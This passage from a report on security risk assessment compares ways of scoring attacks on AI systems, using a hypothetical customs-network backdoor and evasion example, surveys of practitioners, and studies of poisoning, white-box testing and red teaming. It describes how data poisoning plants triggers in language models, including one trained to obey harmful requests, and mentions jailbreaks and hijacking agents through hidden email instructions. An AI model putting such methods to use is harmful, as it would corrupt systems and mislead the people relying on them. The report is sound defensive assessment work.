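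| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is the kind a developer shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs it for less than a day, "moderate" for less than a month, and "difficult" for a month or more. If the attacker can't get access for long enough, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible and doesn't add up the points.

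A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A low total means an easy attack, so the most worrying attacks score lowest in the Common Criteria, whereas they score highest in FRAME.

Evaluators use the total mainly to pass or fail a product. If a manufacturer claims its product resists attackers with High potential, and an attack worth 21 points works, the product fails. The total doesn't include harm. It also leaves out motivation, because it is hard to tell from someone's motives how likely they are to attack.

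These points come from the 2022 edition. Common Criteria (2025) has since issued corrections to it, and ISO (2026) published a new edition of the matching international standard in May 2026. An assessor doing a formal evaluation should check both before using the table.

### Official use for biometrics and AI

Governments already apply the Common Criteria to biometric products. The Common Criteria's *CCRA Supporting Documents* lists a document on attacks against fingerprint verification. A technical community for biometrics has also published security requirements and drafted "toolboxes" of presentation attacks. In these attacks, someone shows the sensor a fake finger, face, eye or vein pattern.

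A points table for AI is still being prepared. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 25959, a standard on attack potential for image recognition, was at the working-draft stage in March. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is a precedent for adapting the scheme to one technology. It adds a factor for access to samples of the device.

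The case for an AI table is largely practical. Evaluators must search public sources for possible weaknesses, and about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Under BSI's proposal for the standard, *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, evaluators could skip papers whose attacks take more effort than the product has to withstand. The proposal would restate the five factors in terms that AI researchers use, such as computing time and number of queries.

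For a low-risk product, evaluators would concentrate on black-box attacks. For an automated checkout, they would look at physical attacks, such as a printed patch that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. White-box attacks would matter for a self-driving car. This is a sensible way to rule attacks out, but evaluators would have to revise the scores over time. As the Common Criteria note, an attack that once required an expert may take very little skill after someone releases a free tool for it.

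### Two attacks on the customs network

The hypothetical customs network from the Sandia example shows how the two schemes can differ. The adversary is again someone at the courier company, who can try the green-sticker backdoor or use the network's scores to guide evasion. All inputs below are assumed.

| Common Criteria factor | Backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
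| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 (Moderate) | 17 (Moderate) |

The backdoor ranks first because it takes less effort.

To keep the arithmetic short, the FRAME calculation uses only some of the method's conditions. It uses the corrected formula for impact and assumes that ε is 0.001 and that F is 0 for the hardest attack on the full list and 1 for the easiest. The digital likelihood is zero because the customs authority's own camera takes the photograph that decides what happens to a parcel.

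| FRAME input or result | Backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of putting a marked parcel in front of the camera | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ease of altering the training photographs | 1.0 | Not needed |
| Ease of altering the labels | 1.0 | Not needed |
| Weakness of checks on training data | 0.5 | Not needed |
| Frequency of retraining | 0.4 | Not needed |
| Usefulness of the network's feedback | Not needed | 0.5 |
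| Feasibility, F | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled feasibility, N | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Success rate, R | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Impact, I | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Risk score, S | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Although FRAME rates the backdoor as less feasible than evasion, the backdoor ranks first here too because it has a higher success rate and causes more harm.

Now suppose the authority stops accepting photographs from the courier and trains the network on a random sample from its own camera. The courier only labels these photographs. To get the sticker into enough of them, the adversary has to put it on a large number of real parcels over about two months.

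Under the Common Criteria, the backdoor's opportunity rating goes from moderate to difficult, which adds 6 points, and the longer time adds 3. The backdoor's total rises to 23 while evasion stays at 17, so evasion now ranks first, ahead of the backdoor.

In FRAME, if the score for ease of altering the training photographs falls from 1.0 to 0.1, F for the backdoor also falls to a tenth of its old value. Because FRAME uses a logarithm to calculate N, N falls only from 0.77 to 0.44. The backdoor's risk score drops to 3.2, still above evasion's 2.7, so the order stays the same.

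That result depends on ε. If ε is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the backdoor scores 1.7 after the change and evasion scores 2.6, so the order flips in FRAME as well. The purpose of ε is to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and it does not describe the customs authority, the courier or the network. An assessor who uses FRAME should try several values of ε and distrust any ranking that depends on the choice.

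### Success rates from other systems

Published success rates are the most doubtful input. Researchers choose the conditions for their experiments, and attacks that fail are less likely to appear in a journal. A backdoor that works 80% of the time on a standard set of road-sign photographs might work much less often on crumpled parcels. FRAME's dataset is also uneven, since over half its papers concern images and only 4% of the recorded attacks target availability. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found that ChatGPT had extracted the data with an average accuracy of 0.8.

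In the original customs example, the backdoor ranks first only if its success rate is above about 39%. The assumed 80% is well above that, but the rate for a similar system might differ too much to rely on.

### Trouble with the arithmetic

The Common Criteria's points rank the levels, but the sizes of the gaps between them are largely a convention. The methodology says that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them. If the other factors score zero, an expert who needs a day and specialised equipment and a layman who needs three months and no special equipment both score 10 points. A defence that stops one of these attackers may do nothing about the other. For example, monitoring might well catch the layman during those three months but miss the expert.

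The factors also overlap. In the customs example, one change to the courier's access added points for both opportunity and time. Insiders cause the same problem as in Japan AISI's matrix, because an attack that needs critical knowledge gets 11 points even if the adversary in the threat model already has that knowledge.

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by a French working group from Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, uses averages instead. It rates each attack's technical ease and impact from 1 to 3. Ease is the average of time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access, and impact is the average of availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability. The group doesn't combine the two ratings into a ranking, and it calls its estimates of ease "purely subjective".

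An average can obscure a decisive factor. Suppose an attack requires administrator rights, which scores 1 for access, but scores 3, the easiest rating, on the other four factors. Its average is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 2.6, which rounds up to 3, even though an outsider can't attempt it. FRAME would handle this better because it multiplies its factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero.

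The French impact rating has a different weakness, because assessors can treat an unaffected criterion in two ways. If an attack has no apparent effect on availability, for example, they can give availability a 1 or mark it "not applicable" and leave it out of the average. A model extraction attack that seriously damages only confidentiality scores 3 if the assessor leaves out the other three criteria, but 2 if the assessor gives each of them a 1, since the average of 1.5 is rounded up.

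### Different experts, different scores

Two careful evaluators could also score the customs backdoor very differently. The network is retrained once a year, so the adversary may have to wait many months for the altered photographs to take effect. Under the Common Criteria, time includes the time spent sustaining the effort needed to mount the attack, and it isn't obvious whether waiting counts as effort. If it does, and the wait is longer than six months, time scores 19 instead of 4, which raises the original total from 14 to 29 and moves the backdoor from Moderate to Beyond High.

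Numbers don't remove this kind of disagreement and can make it harder to see. A manager who reads "5.5" and "2.7" may assume that someone measured them. The British security professionals described earlier disagreed widely when they ranked attacks, and there is little reason to think they would have agreed on how many points to give each one.

### Why write the numbers down

The best reply to these objections is that people can check an explicit score. Anyone who reads FRAME's printed formula for impact can see that it gives lower values to more harmful attacks. With that formula, the customs backdoor would score 0.6 and evasion 1.8, so the backdoor would rank second despite being more harmful.

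The same kind of check reveals a problem in how Shapira and colleagues update a score after the owner adds a defence. In their example, the defence cuts the success rate of the top attack on the review model to 30%, so they multiply its score by 0.3, from 5.984 to 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate. If the attack had worked 60% of the time before the defence, its score should only halve, to about 3.0.

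The Common Criteria's worked example is inconsistent with its rating table. In the example, an attacker guesses a numeric password in about 42 hours. The example gives this attack 1 point and rates it below Basic, but the table has no rating below Basic, which starts at 0. The example also assumes "easy" access, which should add a point.

Mistakes like these would be much harder to find in a specialist's unexplained opinion that the backdoor "feels worse". Written instructions can also help people agree, as they did in the payment-agent study described earlier.

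An explicit score is also easier to revise. The customs authority could report that the backdoor ranks first as long as it works more than 39% of the time, then test how often it works on its own system. Its staff could train a copy of the network on photographs with the sticker, send some marked boxes past the camera, and count how many the copy releases. If only a quarter get through, the authority can replace 0.8 with 0.25, which lowers the backdoor's score to 1.7 and moves evasion to the top of the list.

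## How assumed attackers compare with real ones

The customs authority can measure how often a backdoor works on its own network, but it can't as easily check what someone at the courier company could reach or whether they would bother to attack. All the methods described so far take those points from the threat model, so if it is wrong, the ranking will be too. Two surveys of people who build AI systems give some evidence on how realistic the usual assumptions are, but both are several years old and provide little evidence about AI agents.

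### What practitioners had encountered

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who worked with machine learning, mostly at organisations in Europe and the US, whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

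Three of the five cases were evasion. In one, job applicants flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. In the more detailed one, a partner company's employees were labelling training data and feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. A threat model that covered only hackers and competitors would have left out these employees.

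The 3.6% is an unreliable estimate of how common attacks were, because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and participants could report only the attacks they noticed.

The reasons participants gave for dismissing an attack are more useful to an assessor. Fourteen people considered poisoning irrelevant because outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to try. An assessor following Sandia's rule would reason in much the same way. But five of the people who dismissed evasion seemed to misunderstand it, because they talked about training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter. People who knew more about attacks on machine learning tended to be more worried about them. An assessor should therefore check a developer's statement that "no one can access the training samples."

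Experts at a July 2022 workshop had a similar impression, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023). Attacks on AI had so far occurred mostly in research settings, but the participants expected more of them, especially where defeating a model would bring money or a strategic advantage. The extraction campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026 fits that prediction well.

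### What outsiders could reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Each participant described one AI project and said who could access its training data, model, inputs and outputs. The researchers then counted how many projects gave outsiders the access each well-known attack needs.

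| Attack | What the outsider needs | Projects where outsiders had it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

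These are shares of all 271 participants, a quarter of whom skipped at least one question about access, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. The figures also exclude employees and clients, so the disgruntled labellers in the earlier survey would not have counted as outsiders if they had worked for the company itself.

Every attack was possible against some systems, but researchers often assumed more access than outsiders had. The mismatch was clearest in the number of queries. In a review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. More than a third allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit.

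For an assessor, the exact number of queries in a published attack therefore often matters less than whether the system limits queries at all. Grosse and colleagues also warn against relying on such limits in a security assessment, because someone can change them. If the benefits office dismisses model extraction because claimants can submit only one claim a month, it should reconsider when it opens an online eligibility checker.

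The researchers found no link between participants' security knowledge and how much access their projects gave outsiders. A vendor with a strong security team may still allow unlimited queries to its model, perhaps because its business depends on them.

An average across 271 projects doesn't show what an attacker can access in any one of them. The answers are self-reported, and most came from Europe and North America. The survey is most useful for checking habitual assumptions. If a threat model assumes that an outsider has a copy of the model or a tenth of the training data, its author should be able to explain how the outsider would get it.

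### Whether attackers compute gradients

An attacker who could calculate a subtle alteration to an image may still prefer an easier method. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful incidents involving AI. They found no evidence that any real incident involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

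Researchers obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found that tricks attackers had used for decades still worked on a modern detector.

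This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the sample consisted of pages that the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "safe" and been left out. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Other case studies explain why a simple attack might be the better choice. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, which mixed machine learning with other techniques. The first layers blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Fooling one model would have achieved little, and a spammer couldn't easily tell which change had helped, because the final decision drew on several layers and took time.

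A 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector shows how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. The entrants had to succeed with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. The winners' attack took less effort as measured by queries, but it may well have taken more of their time.

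Researchers rarely count the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. This is a reason to be cautious about BSI's proposal to express attack potential for AI in terms such as computing time and number of queries. An evaluator who counted only those two would miss much of the effort and money an attack takes.

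Collections of real cases can mislead assessors. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. In some of them, a successful attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would have a reason to. The techniques may still be worth testing.

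### The dispute over white-box testing

White-box tests may seem a waste of effort if real attackers seldom use gradients and outsiders seldom have the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for systems that watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. An intruder doesn't have the model's gradients and can't query the system, which isn't designed to answer outsiders. Many features of network traffic also depend on each other, so an intruder can't change them freely. Blind changes are more practical because they need no queries and no knowledge of the model. By this reasoning, most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

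One defense of white-box tests is that attackers can find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best, and repeats. A gradient would mainly save this attacker time, so a white-box test can still find weaknesses that matter. But the attacker needs some way to tell which change worked best, and an intruder on the network may not have one.

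Supporters of white-box testing also argue that hiding information from attackers tends to fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some seemed strong because they made the model's gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers found ways round this and defeated seven of the nine. The result shows that a model can remain vulnerable after the standard attack stops working, but it isn't direct evidence about secret models, because these defences hid only the gradients.

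The strongest reply is that attackers can download open-weight models and practise on them. Sinha and colleagues add that developers can't fix a weakness in copies people already have. Some attacks also transfer to other models, as some did in the hijacking competition.

The 4.1% figure for white-box evasion probably understates the problem. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of participants said they took models from third parties and trained them further. If a company keeps its own version private, an outsider has no access to that model and the project doesn't count towards the 4.1%. But the outsider may be able to download the original and practise on that. Grosse and colleagues don't report how many of the originals were public, so nobody can correct the figure from their data.

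Each side is right about some systems. If an agency trained an intrusion detector on its own traffic and never released it, an outsider is unlikely to have white-box access, but if the agency runs an unmodified open-weight model, any outsider can have it. The assessor can often find out which case applies by asking the vendor which model it started from. If the vendor refuses to answer, it is safer to assume that the adversary can find out.

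### Counting poisoned documents

Assumptions about poisoning have changed more recently. Researchers usually describe a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controls. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), for example, records the amount of poisoned data in each study as a percentage.

Many published attacks look unrealistic in how much training data they require. Grosse and colleagues considered 16 poisoning papers. In 13 of them, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. The researchers gave the example of a company where an attacker can reach only 1% of the data. Most academic attacks needed more, which seemed to limit their usefulness.

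The October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, undermines this reasoning for language models. The team trained 72 models of four sizes, giving larger models more text, as is normal. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The team wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

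The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training text.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. An assessor who started from that assumption would have overestimated how much text the attacker needed by a factor of about 600.

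Ranking systems by the share of training data that outsiders can contribute can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose one department trains a language model on 10,000 documents, and outsiders can contribute 1% of them, or 100 documents. Another department trains on 100 million documents, and outsiders can contribute only 0.001%, or 1,000 documents. The first department is a thousand times more exposed by share, but outsiders can give the second ten times as many documents, which is four times as many as the attack needed in the experiments. The threat model should state how many documents the adversary could add, and give the percentage only as a supplement.

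The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study leaves several steps of a real attack untested. Commercial developers train a model further after its initial training, partly to make it safe, and the researchers didn't check whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive this. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers tested only a few simple behaviours, and making an agent steal files in particular circumstances might take many more poisoned documents. They also put the documents straight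 into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to publish them where a developer will collect them and get them past any filters. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

The study also covered only language models, so it provides no evidence on how many photographs with a green sticker it would take to poison the customs network, or how many false claims would corrupt the benefits office's decision trees. Even for language models, the study doesn't by itself justify ranking poisoning high, because making a model produce gibberish on command may do little harm.

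### Whether a lack of skill still protects a system

Assessors also give a low rank to attacks that require expertise. On Japan AISI's matrix, an attack that needs advanced expertise gets the lowest score for feasibility. This reasoning may be weaker now that attackers can get help from AI.

*AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, describes two incidents from earlier that year. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, and reportedly used stolen login details to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second check on users' identity. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against security products. The agents looked for new techniques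 in security research, tried them out and reported the results.

Both are attacks made with AI, rather than attacks on AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email is attacking a person, with the chatbot as a tool. Hiding instructions in an email to hijack an AI agent is an attack on AI, and the attacker may not need AI to do it. A rise in attacks made with AI isn't direct evidence of a rise in attacks on AI. An earlier GAO publication, *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), reports that attackers have many techniques that work against generative AI systems and that no current system is immune.

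AI can be both the weapon and the target in the same attack. Many security products use machine learning, so a laboratory that keeps altering malicious code until a product misses it may be carrying out evasion by trial and error. This resembles the gradient-free attacker described above, except that AI agents make and test the changes. The teams of agents that wrote hijacking attacks in the November 2026 study are a clearer example.

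In the February incident, AI seems to have let an unskilled person attack on a larger scale, but the weaknesses they exploited were basic. The incident therefore doesn't show that such a person could plant a backdoor in a model or reconstruct its training data.

Evidence from a larger number of attackers supports the same conclusion as GAO's. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Because AI can link many of these stages, older ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones had become less effective. The 832 accounts may not be typical, since they were a small fraction of those banned over the period and were chosen because there was enough detail to study them.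 They also include only people Anthropic caught.

The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort that cyberattacks require. Time and expertise are two of the five factors in the Common Criteria's attack potential score, so an assessor can estimate how such a reduction would change a ranking. In the customs example, evasion scored 17 points and the backdoor 14, which made the backdoor the easier attack. If AI tools let a proficient attacker do an expert's work on evasion in a week instead of a month, evasion would lose three points for expertise and three for time. Its total would fall to 11, which would rank it ahead of the backdoor.

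AI would probably help less with the backdoor, because much of the work is getting photographs into the archive. If AI did let a layman plan the backdoor in the same month, its total would also fall to 11, and the two attacks would tie.

The points for knowledge and opportunity stay the same in both cases. A chatbot can explain how to poison a training set, but it can't give a stranger permission to add photographs to it. So lack of access is still a much better reason for a low rank than lack of skill, though AI can also help people break into the computers where training data and models are stored.

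According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), there are no widely accepted frameworks for measuring how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. GAO's experts raised the same problem. An assessor could score each attack twice, once for an attacker without AI tools and once for an attacker with current ones. An attack that ranks low without AI tools but higher with them deserves a test.

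### Red teams that test only the model

A red team's tests ought to correct a poor threat model, but critics say that AI red teams often fail to do this. Prominent critics include researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) summarises earlier SEI research, which found that teams testing generative AI concentrate on the model instead of the whole system and don't connect their results to real harm.

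Sinha and colleagues give jailbreaking as an example. Researchers have worked hard to raise the success rate of attacks that make a chatbot produce forbidden information, often without asking whether the attacker could find the same information through a web search. An attack that succeeds in 90% of tests may therefore pose only a minor risk. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams write an explicit threat model, base it on intelligence about real attackers, and update it often. They don't object to speculative threat models in research if researchers state their assumptions and keep to them.

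Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming should start much earlier. Companies usually test a system they have already built, but a red team could ask at the outset whether the task needs AI at all, and how someone might exploit the system once it is running. They also cite research showing that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. This advice could have helped the benefits office before it decided whether to retrain its decision trees on past claims.

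Walsh and colleagues tried a broader approach in a war game about a swarm of drones guarding a military base. One team defended the system, and another, which knew nothing about its internals, planned attacks on it. Both used versions of a method that starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, the intruders drew a drone off its route by creating ambiguous signals, because the drone automatically investigated anything unclear. This attack needed no gradients or access to the model, and the defenders could not counter it. A plan to disguise intruders as friendly troops failed because friendly troops carried identifying tags.

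Both teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first and loss of life third. Assessors who rank attacks only by what the owner fears most may give too little attention to the losses that attackers most want to cause.

The war game doesn't prove that the method works better than ordinary red teaming, because no other team attacked the same system in the usual way. The outcomes also seem to be judgements made during the exercise rather than measurements on real drones. The researchers reached no verdict on one attack, a printed pattern meant to hide intruders from the drones' cameras. The defenders had considered two defences, but someone would have to print the pattern and fly a drone over it to find out whether either worked.
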